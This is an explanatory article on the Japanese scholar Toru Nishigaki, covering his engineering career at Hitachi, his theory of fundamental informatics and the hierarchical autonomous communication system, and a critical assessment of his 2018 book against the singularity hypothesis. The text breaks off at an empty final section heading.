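# Toru Nishigaki: from Hitachi engineer to founder of fundamental informatics

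## His career: Hitachi, Stanford and three universities

Toru Nishigaki (西垣通), born in Tokyo in 1948, is a Japanese information scholar and professor emeritus of the University of Tokyo. He began his career as a computer engineer at Hitachi, spent time at Stanford University, and moved into university teaching in the late 1980s. He founded fundamental informatics, a theory of information that starts from living things, and has long criticised engineers' and futurists' larger hopes for artificial intelligence.

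That criticism reached Japanese readers at the height of an AI boom. In *第3次AIブームと企業におけるAIの活用* (The Third AI Boom and the Use of AI in Companies), Nasuno counted the articles on the website of the *Nihon Keizai Shimbun*, a business newspaper, that used the term "AI". The number rose from 574 in 2015 to 2,106 in 2016 and 5,662 in 2018, before falling to 5,099 in 2020. Nishigaki published *AI Genron* in 2018, the peak year. The book argues against the singularity hypothesis (the prediction that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence and then transform civilisation). Yamamoto writes in the book review *Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron* that it examines AI from the sides of both technology and philosophy. Nishigaki had worked on both, and he was hard to dismiss as a humanist with no technical experience because he had taken part in the previous AI boom as an engineer.

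Hitachi, his former employer, also published a serial interview with him, prompted by the excitement after Google's AlphaGo program beat a world champion at the board game Go. Its introduction, in *AIの真の可能性を見極めよ* (Discern the True Potential of AI), presents Nishigaki as a calm observer of the frenzy who had followed AI research since the 1980s. Kodansha, which publishes his AI books, went further in 2026. The headline over Miyamoto's article, *生成AIは、われわれに幸福をもたらすのか？* (Will Generative AI Bring Us Happiness?), calls Nishigaki a leading authority. Kodansha has an interest in selling his books, so the Hitachi interview is probably the better sign of his standing.

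### Three AI booms

Nishigaki's career is hard to understand without the three booms in artificial intelligence that Japanese writers usually count, the first two of which were followed by disappointment. The first boom came after the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which gave the field its name. According to the Hitachi journal article *人間を指向した研究開発* (2009) (Human-Oriented Research and Development), researchers through the 1960s had very little computing power and worked on searching for solutions within fixed rules, often in board games. The second boom, in the 1980s, rested on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The third came in the 2010s with deep learning, in which networks of many layers learn patterns from large amounts of data. Hitachi Hyoron's *予測不能な時代に向けて協創の舞台を創る* (Creating a Stage for Collaboration in an Unpredictable Age) credits deep learning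 with opening new possibilities in language understanding, and with making 2045, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date for the singularity, look realistic to many people.

### Mainframes at Hitachi

Nishigaki studied in the Department of Mathematical Engineering and Information Physics at the University of Tokyo's School of Engineering, then joined Hitachi to research and develop software. He later held a Doctor of Engineering degree. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder, gives these details in a profile attached to *To the Future of People and Information Technology*, his joint interview with the entrepreneur Dominique Chen and the science-and-society scholar Arisa Ema. In the interview, he says he began by designing a mathematical model of the operating system of a mainframe, the kind of large central computer that companies and public bodies then used to run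 their business.

An operating system divides the processor, memory and disks among competing jobs, and a mathematical model lets engineers estimate how long those jobs will wait. The simplest textbook model (not Nishigaki's own) has one processor, requests that arrive at random, and an average of s seconds of work per request. If the processor is busy for a fraction u of the time, the average response time is s / (1 − u) seconds. The average response therefore takes twice as long as the work itself at half load, and ten times as long at 90 per cent load. Because response time rises fastest near full load, a designer who relies on intuition can badly misjudge the delays in a heavily used system.

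Odaka (2005), in *ユビキタスへの歩み* (Steps Towards the Ubiquitous), looks back on four decades of designing Hitachi's large computers. The earliest jobs were accounts and stock control, which a computer could process in batches. In the 1970s and 1980s demand shifted to online work, where response time mattered because a clerk or customer was waiting for the answer. Odaka's most vivid memory of that period is the seat reservation system used at the ticket counters of Japan's railways. A plan to expand it to 700,000 seats in September 1972 gave Odaka's team little time to make the machine much faster. Banks followed with a second generation of online systems in the 1970s and a third in the 1980s, when cash machines were spreading. Billing systems needed the same speed and reliability.

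For each new model, Hitachi's designers aimed to at least double the processor performance of the previous one. When that wasn't enough, they added processors that worked in parallel, up to four in the M-200H, whose development began in 1977. Extra processors complicate the operating system, which must divide the work among them and keep them from interfering with one another. Nishigaki's modelling was part of the software side of this effort to raise performance.

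He rose to senior researcher. His time at the factory left him with the view, which he shared with JST decades later, that people busy with development have little time to think about the social effects of what they make. Odaka's memoir unintentionally supports this. It mentions "society" often, but nearly always as a source of demand for faster and more reliable machines, which the engineers supplied. It treats a salesman's story that bank customers were ordering extra machines by telephone as proof of success. This is not a fault in a memoir about hardware, but it shows how a capable engineer could spend a working life on systems that reorganised banking and travel and have no occasion to ask what else they changed.

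### Stanford and the second boom

In 1980, Nishigaki was a visiting researcher at Stanford. He told JST that knowledge engineering was fashionable there and that researchers were eagerly building expert systems meant to stand in for professionals such as doctors and lawyers.

In outline, an engineer interviewed a specialist and wrote down what the specialist knew as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A medical rule might link a set of symptoms and a laboratory result to a likely infection. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, took the facts of a new case, found the rules whose conditions they met, added the conclusions to those facts, and repeated this until it reached a recommendation. The approach works where specialists can put their knowledge into words and the rules cover the cases that arise, but much of what a good doctor knows meets neither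 condition.

At Stanford, Nishigaki encountered both the most ambitious AI programme of the day and people who questioned such programmes. Science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and society shape each other, was popular on the campus, and people openly argued about the effects of technology. He credits this environment, which Hitachi had not offered, with giving him the chance to look at his own research from a social standpoint.

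In 1981 Japan announced its fifth-generation computer programme, which was to combine very dense chips, databases, artificial intelligence and better interfaces. *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, by Gaines, describes the planned machines as "closer to people" in how they communicate and handle knowledge. The plan shocked people abroad, Gaines writes, and Western research quickly changed direction to match it. After his return, Nishigaki worked on fifth-generation development for a while before becoming a critic. Hard work at the factory damaged his health, and in the late 1980s he left for a university post.

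Soon afterwards, by his account, the boom collapsed and AI research entered its "winter". He says AI failed in Japan because developers put great effort into the technology but ignored the philosophy behind it and hardly considered what AI meant or what it would do to society.

Writing from Hitachi itself supports this diagnosis as a description of the engineers' habits. *人間を指向した研究開発* says that during the first boom engineers did not look deeply into what human intelligence is, philosophically, and worked instead on imitating its parts: seeing objects, recognising speech, reasoning with symbols. The second boom looks similar in *AI実用化の動向と日立製作所の取り組み* (Trends in Practical AI and Hitachi's Activities, 1990). That article defines AI as the work of explaining the intellectual abilities of living things, above all humans, and reproducing them in machines. The goal is a machine that matches or exceeds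 human abilities, is easier to use and relieves people of work. Nishigaki would later press the question of whether a machine can have such abilities in the same sense as a living thing.

The diagnosis is weaker, though, as an explanation of the failure. The timing is less neat than he suggests. In November 1990 Hitachi was still reporting that expert systems had settled into practical use the year before, that the number of companies adopting them for competitive advantage was rising fast, and that the results were large. Some of that is a vendor's optimism, but it doesn't describe an AI winter. The third boom is a bigger problem for his explanation. It took off because of deep learning, a technical advance, and not because anyone had first settled what intelligence is. If a missing philosophy had been the main obstacle in the 1980s, one would expect it to have remained so. Nishigaki's complaint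 that developers gave too little thought to social effects does not depend on this explanation, and it holds up better.

### From engineer to author

The change of profession gave him room to continue the philosophical study of AI he had begun on his own in the 1980s. He drew mainly on the French postmodern thinkers, an unusual choice for someone trained in mathematical engineering. He taught first at Meiji University in Tokyo. His early books include *Digital Narcissus*, about the pioneers of computing, and *Multimedia*, about a term then in wide use.

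The second of these shows what he could offer other scholars. In *マルチ・メディアと新しい公共圏の可能性* (Multimedia and the Possibility of a New Public Sphere), Abe notes that multimedia has no general definition yet and borrows Nishigaki's: media that use digital technology to integrate information in several forms, such as sound, images and documents. By Abe's reading, this includes the World Wide Web and the CD-ROM but excludes the older computer networks, which carried only text. It also excludes ordinary video tape, because nobody can rework, edit and exchange its contents as they can with digital material. Abe needed the term for an argument about public debate and democracy, at a time when, in Abe's view, Japanese discussion of multimedia dealt almost entirely with its economic side.

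In 2000 the University of Tokyo opened its Graduate School of Interdisciplinary Information Studies, known together with its teaching body as the Interfaculty Initiative in Information Studies. The school aimed to integrate the liberal arts with computer engineering. Nishigaki joined as one of the founding staff and has been developing fundamental informatics ever since. The post suited his history especially well because the social questions that had been outside his job at Hitachi were part of the school's stated purpose.

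The final goal of his 2014 book *What Is "Justice" in the Internet Society?: Collective Intelligence and New Democracy*, Nishigaki told JST, is to set standards for such things as justice, safety and profit in the form of algorithms, by connecting social science and public philosophy with the decisions that AI makes. He therefore does not simply want machines kept out of human affairs. But two respectable standards conflict. A utilitarian seeks the most benefit for the whole community, and may accept a heavy loss for a few people if everyone else gains enough. A liberal in the philosophical sense starts from each member's basic rights, which no total of benefits can override. Nishigaki proposes to balance the two through dialogue.

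His proposal leaves open how to program a balance that people reach by talking. An algorithm needs a definite rule, but the balance may differ in each case and each community. Perhaps people have to talk first and program the result afterwards, while remaining free to reopen it. It is still an engineer's proposal, because he wants a society's values built into the machine.

### Later posts and present position

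After leaving the University of Tokyo, which made him professor emeritus, Nishigaki became a professor in the Department of Communication at Tokyo Keizai University. He held that post when he spoke to JST in the late 2010s. He was also an adviser to the agency's Human Information Technology Ecosystem programme, which funds research on how people and information technology can fit together.

His advice to the programme came directly from his own experience. He asked that it include engineers from development projects as well as academic AI researchers. He thought that writers and artists who warn about runaway technology are mostly venting their feelings, and that the people who build the systems have to think the problem through from the inside. He admitted that those people have the least time to do so. He praised Chen as one of the few people in Japan who managed both to run a company and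 to do research.

In May 2026 Kodansha published his *AI Anthropology* (AI人類学), on ethics in the age of generative AI. The same month, the newspaper supplement Asahi Shimbun GLOBE+ interviewed him about children and digital technology in *リンゴが何にも言わなくても* (Even If the Apple Says Nothing, 2026). Its profile lists his field as informatics but no current post, and describes him as professor emeritus of the University of Tokyo, a former senior researcher at Hitachi and a former visiting researcher at Stanford.

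## Fundamental informatics: a theory of information that starts from life

In *The Range of Fundamental Informatics* (2012), Nishigaki describes asking graduate students what information is and how to measure it. Their answers were confused and conflicting. He also asks a question of his own. If a thick book holds more information than a thin one, is it contradictory for a reader to finish a thick book and complain of getting little information from it?

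Nishigaki thinks the study of information has moved too far towards applied work that produces quick results. Information engineering deals with formal signs and electrical signals. Applied informatics brings computers into other disciplines, and socio-information studies examines the information society with the older methods of the humanities and social sciences. All three fields use the concept of information, but their researchers seldom examine it. Fundamental informatics is meant to give these fields a common foundation.

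### What Shannon's measure leaves out

The engineers' measure comes from Claude Shannon, who worked out a mathematical theory of communication in the middle of the twentieth century. It depends only on probability. A message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a rare message carries more than a common one. A source that chooses among messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on produces, on average,

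H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

bits per message. Take a weather station that sends one of four words (the example is an illustration, not Nishigaki's). If sun, cloud, rain and snow are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the words carry 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and H falls to 1.75. An engineer can now give the common words shorter codes, and H is the limit below which the average length cannot go.

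The result would be the same if the station sent four nonsense syllables with the same frequencies. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, whether it concerns a patient's survival or a parking space. Nishigaki acknowledges that Shannon knew he had left meaning out. The trouble came when others applied the theory to human conversation. Nishigaki singles out the linguist Roman Jakobson, whose diagram of communication encouraged people to think of meaning as an object passed from sender to receiver.

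A thick book can contain a great many bits and still change very little in its reader, because the bits and their effect on the reader are "information" in two different senses. Nishigaki wants a theory of what happens in the reader.

### Life, social and mechanical information

By "meaning" Nishigaki mainly intends value for a living thing, rather than a dictionary definition. When an organism chooses an action that proves useful, the choice enters its "meaning structure", a stock of past meanings that guides its next choice. An outside stimulus can trigger a change in this structure, but the structure itself determines what the change will be. Nishigaki calls this change **life information**. When someone reads a book, it takes the form of firing patterns in the brain, shaped by that person's memories, so two readers of the same page get different information.

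Nishigaki defines information as "a pattern by which a living thing generates patterns", in the English version given by Hashimoto (2011) in *Autopoiesis, Observation and Informatics*. This definition covers any organism. According to Kato's (2017) summary of the theory in *Reinterpretation of Leviathan by Fundamental Informatics*, it includes genetic, metabolic, immune and nervous processes.

Most life information never leaves the body, but it gives rise to **social information** when a person observes an impression and describes it in signs that others share, such as words or pictures. Suppose the reader emails a friend about the book. The mail program processes the letters by rules that don't depend on their meaning, and the network carries them as electrical signals. Signs handled apart from their meaning are **mechanical information**, which is what Shannon's measure applies to. Mechanical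 information doesn't require a computer, since an ancient scribe copying out characters was already handling it.

In Nishigaki's theory, the three kinds of information are nested, so all mechanical information is social information and all social information is life information. He complains that beginners treat them as separate categories, namely DNA, the mass media and digital data. Expression in signs adds one dimension and handling the signs on their own adds another, but the original meaning stays in the background. He therefore rejects the idea that what travels over the internet has no meaning for life. When the friend opens the email and is moved by it, new life information arises. The process also runs in both directions within one person, because words and images call each other up.

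Sadao Takeuchi objected in 2011 that a theory rooted in life information ignores the effect of society on people's lives. Nishigaki answered that social activity and information technology are what put life under pressure in an information society, and that his theory analyses exactly this. His answer shows that the theory can accommodate the problem, but to address it further, the theory needs to explain how a society can constrain people who make their own meanings.

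### Closed systems and their observers

Nishigaki builds that account on autopoiesis, an idea Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela put forward in the early 1970s. A cell's chemical reactions produce the components that keep those reactions going, including the membrane that holds them together. A machine is "allopoietic" because others make it and it makes things other than itself.

A chapter in Waseda University's repository, *オートポイエーシス論* (The Theory of Autopoiesis), lists four marks of an autopoietic system: autonomy, individuality, a boundary the system sets for itself, and the absence of inputs and outputs. The last has caused much misunderstanding, since cells take in food. The chapter explains that the claim is about production. Food enters the cell and outside events can disturb it, but neither determines how the cell produces its components.

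Maturana came to the idea by studying pigeons. When he shone light into a pigeon's eye, he found no clear correlation between the wavelength and the pattern of excitation in the retina. Nishigaki takes this to mean that the pigeon's nervous system observes the world by reference to its own past, and is closed in that sense.

Norbert Wiener's original cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, assumed an observer outside the system. Heinz von Foerster's second-order cybernetics included the observer in the model. Bruce Clarke and Mark Hansen call this approach and related theories neocybernetics, and in 2009 Nishigaki came to see his own work as part of the same movement.

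Neocybernetics does not assume a single ready-made world that everyone sees, but people still cannot believe whatever they like. Hashimoto cites the psychologist Ernst von Glasersfeld, who held that ideas must be "viable", meaning that they last as long as experience can be fitted into them. Other observers provide a further check on these ideas. On this view, what we call the real world takes shape as many closed observers observe one another.

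### HACS: how closed minds seem to communicate

If every mind is closed, nobody can transmit meaning to anyone else. Maturana and Varela accepted this conclusion. Nishigaki also accepts it, strictly speaking, but he thinks merely repeating it doesn't help in a society that relies on the idea of transmission. He sets out to model how the appearance of transmission arises.

He takes one part of the model from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a society consists of communications, not people. Each communication leads to another, and this chain sustains the society. Kawashima, in *未来技術の倫理* (The Ethics of Future Technology), illustrates the point with a convenience store till. If another cashier or even a machine takes over, nothing changes for the economy as long as customers can pay. The cashier's private thoughts play no part unless the cashier communicates them.

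Luhmann treated minds and social systems as equals, each part of the other's environment. Nishigaki thought this missed the obvious fact that people live under laws and company rules. His hierarchical autonomous communication system (HACS) keeps communications as the components but adds levels, and it always includes a human mind as observer.

Hashimoto gives a test for such a hierarchy. An observer notes that system A runs by its own rules, then takes the viewpoint of system B and notes the same of B, going back and forth until both prove stable. A is the higher system if B appears to perform certain functions under A's restrictions when seen from A, but appears unrestricted from its own viewpoint. The higher system therefore restricts the lower one without containing or producing it.

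Nishigaki's example is a company meeting. Employee A makes a proposal, and employee B supports or opposes it. A communication has then taken place within the company's system, and in the theory this is a "pseudo-transmission" of information from A to B. If A says something irrelevant and nobody responds, transmission has failed. An employee who keeps doing this will eventually be pushed out. Yet employees seldom feel that the agenda restricts them, because to them it is the setting in which they think. Over time, their remarks also change the direction of the meetings, so they influence the system above them too.

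Nishigaki claims only that continuing communication is necessary for meaning to get across. It is not sufficient, because B may have agreed to something A never meant, and the minutes would read the same. The model is therefore more useful for explaining how people coordinate than how they understand each other.

Nishigaki extends the theory to knowledge. When two colleagues disagree, neither can settle the matter by looking into the other's mind, so they appeal to precedent, custom or what the boss wants. The outcome becomes part of the organisation's stock of meanings and helps to decide the next dispute. Nishigaki calls this "pseudo-objective knowledge". He includes science because, although scientific claims face strict tests of logic and evidence, a specialist community still judges them by its own accumulated standards.

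Nishigaki uses a computer simulation by Asaki Nishikawa to consider whether equals talking online could produce such knowledge without an authority. The simulation was originally designed to study the relation of mind and body in AI. In it, closed units that began as equals exchanged abilities and views of the world, and a dominant central unit emerged. Groups with such a centre became stable when they observed each other. Applied to people, this suggests that a boss may emerge whose opinion then passes for everyone's knowledge. Nishigaki admits that the simulation is abstract and rests on many assumptions, so it offers little more than a reason to be suspicious of online equality.

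### The pig in the classroom

Between 1990 and 1992, a class at a Japanese elementary school raised a young pig to eat it, so that the children would understand the importance of life and food. The experiment caused an ethical controversy and later became a film, *School Days With a Pig* (2008). Nishida and Takenouchi (2017) analyze the case using HACS in *Approach to Ethical Issues Based on Fundamental Informatics*.

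The children gave the pig a name and soon treated it as a friend or classmate. Their interactions with it formed a communication system, the higher HACS. The lower systems were the minds of the children and the pig. Each mind ran by its own rules, but from the higher level it looked like a participant with a role. Whether or not the pig really understood the children, information seems to pass between them as long as the higher system keeps going.

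Such a system also has norms, which guide communication and help it to continue. Here the norm was something like "behave as a classmate". It does not cover pork, which people interpret as a sign but do not communicate with. To eat the pig, the children would have had to drop the norm and stop being its classmates, and Nishida and Takenouchi think this would have felt to them close to murder. Livestock farmers protect themselves by keeping many animals at once, leaving them unnamed and limiting the relationship to between six months and a year. The children had one named pig for 900 days before it went to a meat-processing centre.

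The analysis explains the children's distress well, without ranking animals by intelligence. It is less convincing as a guide to how people should treat animals, because it could give two identical pigs, one a farmer's and one the children's, different moral standing depending on what people chose to do with them. The model also has an internal difficulty, because HACS requires a human observer. A person must therefore describe the world from the pig's viewpoint, and that description is partly a guess.

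### Where living things and machines part

Nishigaki relies most on the distinction between autonomous and heteronomous systems. A living thing is autonomous because it makes and changes its own operating rules. Yamamoto highlights a further step in the argument, which is that how a living thing changes its rules also changes, in ways nobody outside can know. A machine is heteronomous because people set its rules from outside, and they can in principle inspect those rules, however hard that may be in practice.

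Nishigaki explains the difference between machines and living things through time. Given a machine's complete past inputs, an observer can recompute its next output at any time, as programmers do when they debug. A living thing's response also depends on the history of its own operations, in a way that an observer cannot determine. An owner can predict from habit that a pet will probably eat its favourite food, but the pet may still refuse, and the owner can only guess why.

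Machine learning looks like a counterexample, because nobody writes the rules that a trained system uses. For example, a small program might multiply its input x by a number w, which starts at 1. It is trained on one example, in which x = 2 should give 6. After each attempt, it increases w by one tenth of the error times x. The first answer is 2 and the error is 4, so w becomes 1.8. The next answer is 3.6, and w becomes 2.28. Eventually w settles close to 3, a value that no programmer typed in. A large network adjusts far more numbers, and even its makers may be unable to say what rule those numbers amount to.

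Nishigaki anticipates this objection in a note, where he replies that people have set both a learning machine's initial rules and the rule for changing them. Anyone with the starting value, the examples and the correction rule can replay every step above. The same reply applies to a program that rewrites its own learning rule, since a copy started in the same state and given the same inputs would rewrite it in the same way. If the system uses random numbers, the observer has to record those too. To "inspect" a computation here means to replay it, which doesn't require understanding it.

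So the reply works for machines, but the argument is weaker for living things. Depending on their own history does not set them apart, because w also depends on every earlier correction. The distinction therefore rests on the claim that an animal's way of changing is unknowable *in principle*. Nishigaki derives this from the closure of living systems, but a critic can answer that the obstacle is only practical, since a complete physical record of the animal would make it replayable too.

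He could make a better reply by pointing to where the rules and values come from. In the example, somebody else decided that 6 was the right answer and that errors mattered, whereas an animal's standard of success comes from the work of staying alive. This difference holds even if learned rules remain opaque and animals turn out to be predictable. A machine that maintained itself and acquired its goals by doing so would seriously challenge it. His 2018 book uses the distinction to argue against the hope of human-level AI.

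### Can a society be autopoietic?

The founders of autopoiesis disagreed about how broadly the concept applied. Maturana wanted to extend it to societies, but Varela reserved it for cells and other biological systems and proposed the term "autonomous system" for societies. This was one reason Nishigaki coined a new term, HACS. He regards the disagreement as largely one of terminology, and sees no great theoretical harm in applying autopoiesis broadly to any autonomous system that keeps producing its components.

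Peter Hejl's objections, which *オートポイエーシス論* sets out, concern more than terminology. A society does not physically produce its members, who belong to several social systems at once and can leave them. It also does not control every state of its members, and a society that did would be totalitarian.

Luhmann avoids the first objection by making communications the components. The Waseda chapter also objects to this, because people produce communications and use them as tools, and it is unclear how one communication could produce another. Nishigaki partly avoids this objection because every HACS is coupled to a human mind, but that coupling makes the chain of communications look less self-producing. He could probably stop using the word "autopoiesis" for societies without weakening his theory much, because HACS needs social systems that run by their own rules, and Varela was willing to grant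 that much.

Hideo Kawamoto, the philosopher who translated Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* into Japanese, raises a different challenge. He argues that an autopoietic system draws its own boundary simply by operating, so the theory needs neither an observer nor a hierarchy. Hashimoto sides with Maturana, who treated observation itself as a biological phenomenon to be explained. Hashimoto concedes that autopoiesis requires no hierarchy, but argues that observers construct one because it helps them explain the fiction of transmission, and that it has to prove viable like any other idea.

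### The books and the followers

Nishigaki published *Fundamental Informatics: From Life to Society* in 2004. According to Kato, the book examines how information acquires meaning, and how people come to share that meaning and form a social reality from it. It moves from living systems to minds and then to societies, and leaves mechanical information mainly to engineers. The sequel, *Fundamental Informatics II: For Vital Organization*, develops HACS and deals with systems that combine people and machines. Nishigaki's own list of works dates it to 2008, though Hashimoto gives 2009.

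Nishigaki published an introductory restatement of the theory, *生命と機械をつなぐ知* (Knowledge That Connects Life and Machines), in 2012. It compares the mass media, in which a few professionals address a large public, with the internet, where users and operators influence each other. It also discusses "propagation", the slow change in shared meanings as communications accumulate.

Many of those who took up the theory came from Nishigaki's graduate school. Hashimoto, a doctoral student there in 2011, published a Japanese translation of von Glasersfeld's *Radical Constructivism* under Nishigaki's supervision. Nami Ōi applied neocybernetics to modern haiku, and Atsushi Tsujimoto used fundamental informatics to analyse reporting within companies.

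Shigeo Kawashima wrote a doctoral thesis on what holds online groups together, then turned to the ethics of technology. Kawashima discusses the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones average fell by more than 9 per cent within minutes. Each trading program was following its rules to protect its own funds, but together they set off a chain of sales that nobody could stop in time. The programs were heteronomous, while the larger system of people and software had a momentum of its own. The theory is useful here because it explains how a system can escape control without any machine in it having a mind.

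Dominique Chen, the entrepreneur who later shared the JST interview with Nishigaki, applied the theory to website design. His *Design Theory of Internet Community in the light of Fundamental Informatics* discusses Rigureto, a site where anonymous users posted their troubles and others consoled them. Its operators showed neglected posts more often in the timeline to make a suitable reply more likely. Chen reports that the site became more active, and he uses HACS to describe the gain for both users and community. The theory offers a vocabulary for comparing this change with changes to very different sites, such as one for remixing music, though a designer could have thought of the change without HACS.

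In *Close-and-Open*, Harashima (2015) applied the theory to media art. He argues that a living system must be both open to matter and closed to information, whereas systems built around information technology tend toward only openness or only closure. He suggests that media art can mediate between the two, and his main example is the composer Masahiro Miwa's "Reverse-Simulation Music".

Kato, a scholar of international politics, used the theory to reread Thomas Hobbes, who imagined people without a common power as living in a war of all against all. Kato argues that such a war requires people to recognise that others are willing to fight, which they can do only by communicating. Hobbes's state of nature therefore already contains a social system, and war and peace are both conditions of that system. On this reading, the question is why a social system comes into being at all, rather than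 why a state of war arises, as Hobbes asked.

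## His 2018 book against the singularity hypothesis

The title *AI Genron* (AI原論) means roughly "principles of AI", and the subtitle means "God's rule and human freedom". The book's six chapters begin with whether machines can have minds, move on to cloud computing and recent French philosophy, and end with the history of Christianity. The hypothesis Nishigaki attacks already had a following in Japan. Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015) describes a "Singularity Summit" in Tokyo that sold out quickly, drew more than 600 people and had the economy ministry's support. In 2018 a Government of Japan magazine described the singularity as "coming closer to reality", citing Ponanza, a program that in 2017 had beaten the holder of a top title in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

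### What AI is for

Nishigaki begins by asking what sort of knowledge AI researchers are after. It could be practical knowledge, which helps people and other living things survive, or absolute knowledge, meaning truths that hold everywhere and for everyone. He thinks researchers are confused about which they want.

Yamamoto connects this question with the three AI booms. Researchers in the first hoped to reach absolute truth through logic, those in the second wanted useful knowledge, and those in the third hoped for robots with minds and feelings like ours. Nishigaki sees no fundamental change of method in the third boom, but he thinks it forces people to ask what a mind is, because a machine that judged and acted as people do would raise problems of free will and responsibility.

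The philosopher Kukita (2013), in *人工知能、ロボット、知性* (Artificial Intelligence, Robots and Intelligence), distinguished people who want a useful tool from people who want a mind that approaches or exceeds the human one. This distinction allows for a superhuman machine with an entirely practical job, such as finding medicines. Nishigaki, by contrast, tends to treat "beyond human" and "absolute" as the same ambition, which causes many of the problems with his argument.

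He traces the ambition to naive realism, the belief that the world exists objectively around us, already divided into the things we see. Most people hold this belief, and he says AI researchers do too, although philosophers since Kant have attacked it. If the world were already divided this way, a machine with enough data could discover the categories. Enthusiasts thought this had happened when a Google network learned to recognise cats in images, apparently forming a human concept by itself.

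Nishigaki replies that the network's grouping merely coincided with ours. As a counterexample, he notes that Japanese supermarkets sell yellowtail as *hamachi* if it is farmed and as *buri* if it is wild. The distinction depends on how people raise and sell the fish, so a system that sorts by appearance wouldn't necessarily make it. This is a good objection to big claims about image recognition, but it doesn't show that a machine could never learn the distinction, since labels and price lists record it.

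### The charge of contradiction

Kurzweil expects superhuman intelligence to come partly from reverse-engineering the brain, and he hopes people will eventually upload their minds to computers. Nishigaki finds a contradiction in this. He argues that the human brain is imperfect, so a machine that imitates it will be imperfect too and cannot attain the absolute knowledge Kurzweil seeks.

In *The Dissolution of the Self*, Ishida (2018) judges Nishigaki's critique the most persuasive available and restates it with a second case, in which AI is meant to produce practical knowledge after all. Such knowledge relies on words with loose meanings, so statements that are each acceptable may contradict one another when a computer combines them.

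The argument works against claims that machines will become omniscient, but the singularity hypothesis requires only that they surpass people. Ponanza's makers did not need to be able to beat a shogi champion themselves to build a program that could. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove, without having absolute knowledge of anything.

A copy also doesn't have to stay equal to the original. A faithful copy of an engineer's brain that ran a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and its owner could run many such copies at once. The copies would share the engineer's blind spots and make mistakes faster. But scientists have imperfect brains too, and by checking one another's work against experiments they have learned far more than any of them could alone. Nishigaki would need to explain why copies could not do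 the same. The second branch has a similar weakness, because people also reason with ambiguous words and usually succeed.

His better argument concerns the observer. Neuroscientists describe the brain from outside, and it looks obvious that the brain produces the mind only from that viewpoint. A machine built from their description would reproduce one aspect of a mind and might leave out how the world appears to the person who has it. This is a serious objection to mind uploading, since someone who uploads their mind to survive wants more than a convincing imitation. It is a weaker objection to the idea that machines could outperform humans, because a machine with no inner life might still design a better drug than people can.

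*AI Genron* has a close parallel in biology. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that organisms continually generate the constraints under which they operate, in ways nobody can predict, and that language models lack the organisation this requires, which more parameters or data would not supply. It concludes that current algorithms will not have true agency "any time soon", a more cautious claim than Nishigaki's, which is about what machines are in principle. Because the conclusion concerns agency, it sets no limit on the problems such algorithms can solve.

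### Could a network become a mind?

Nishigaki also considers whether a network of specialised AI systems could produce general intelligence without an artificial brain. Companies already run such systems for tasks such as translation, diagnosis and investment. If the systems exchanged information through the cloud, together they might amount to a general intelligence greater than ours. According to Yamamoto, Nishigaki thinks such a network may come closer to human-like AI than any single machine. He still denies that it would exceed human knowledge, because people specify how it operates and it remains heteronomous (governed by rules from outside itself).

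In a hypothetical case, a medical program labels a patient "high risk", meaning that she needs a further test. An insurer's program receives the label and raises her premium. Both programs have followed their rules, but somebody has to notice that "risk" meant two different things and decide what the insurer's program should do with the label. Connecting more programs creates more such decisions.

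So connection alone does not create understanding. But Nishigaki concludes only that nothing guarantees the network will reach absolute knowledge, which does not prove that it cannot. People write the rules of a market without knowing what prices will result. They could likewise write the rules of a network and get solutions that none of them could have found.

### Meillassoux and the wholly new

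Nishigaki examines the speculative realism of the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux as a possible better foundation for AI than naive realism. Most philosophers since Kant have been what Meillassoux calls correlationists, who hold that we can know things only as they relate to our thinking, not as they are in themselves. Meillassoux believes that we can speak about things independently of us, but denies that they have to be as they are. Chatonsky's *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude* quotes his 2006 formula that only the contingency of what exists is not itself contingent. In his view, mathematics can describe absolute facts, but these facts have no ultimate reason, and even the laws of nature could have been otherwise.

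Nishigaki takes from Meillassoux a distinction between two kinds of chance. When someone rolls a die, nobody knows which face will come up, but the six possibilities are known and their probabilities add up to one. Meillassoux calls such possibilities potentialities. Virtuality is the world's capacity to produce something that was not in any existing set of possibilities, so nobody could have given it a probability beforehand. Nishigaki's example of virtuality is the origin of life.

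He argues that machines deal only in potentialities. A program builds a probability model from past data and uses it to produce an answer. A living thing has to survive in unrepeatable situations that neither it nor its ancestors have met, and it can respond with something really new. He concludes that AI cannot do this and will not surpass human beings as long as algorithms govern it.

The distinction is real, but it does not separate people from machines as neatly as he wants. A program that writes by choosing among 26 letters and a space has a fixed list of options at every step, but it can produce about 10¹⁴³ different texts of 100 characters, and nearly all of those worth writing are still unwritten. If all these texts count as mere potentialities, so does every English sentence of that length that a person writes. If a person's sentence can be new in the deeper sense, Nishigaki needs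 a reason other than the fixed alphabet to deny that a machine's sentence can be.

Meillassoux's own philosophy raises a further problem, because he holds that everything that exists is contingent. If life could appear without precedent in lifeless matter, his principle does not rule out something comparable appearing in a computer.

Nishigaki ultimately rejects speculative realism. Yamamoto explains that Nishigaki treats even statements about the time before humans existed as scientific hypotheses, part of a "story about the world" that scientists accept for now and sometimes correct. He therefore returns to correlationism, which, like neocybernetics, gives the observer an important role. This makes his use of virtuality awkward, because he keeps the distinction but rejects the realism that supported it.

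The chapter is also easy to misread. Ishida, a sympathetic philosopher, uses "speculative realism" for the view that the universe looks as it does because humans see it that way, which is nearly the position Meillassoux set out to refute.

Nishigaki also borrows a speculative realist account that fits his theory better. In this account, a living thing screens out most of the flow of matter around it and attends to what affects its survival. It can die by growing so indifferent that nothing reaches it, or by spreading its interest so widely that it dissolves. Nishigaki takes the second death as a warning about AI and the modern faith in progress. For him, meaning is value for a living thing, so a mind that attended equally to everything could no longer find anything meaningful. This is a good reason not to want to become such a mind, though it doesn't prevent anyone from building a machine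 like that.

### Who answers for the decision

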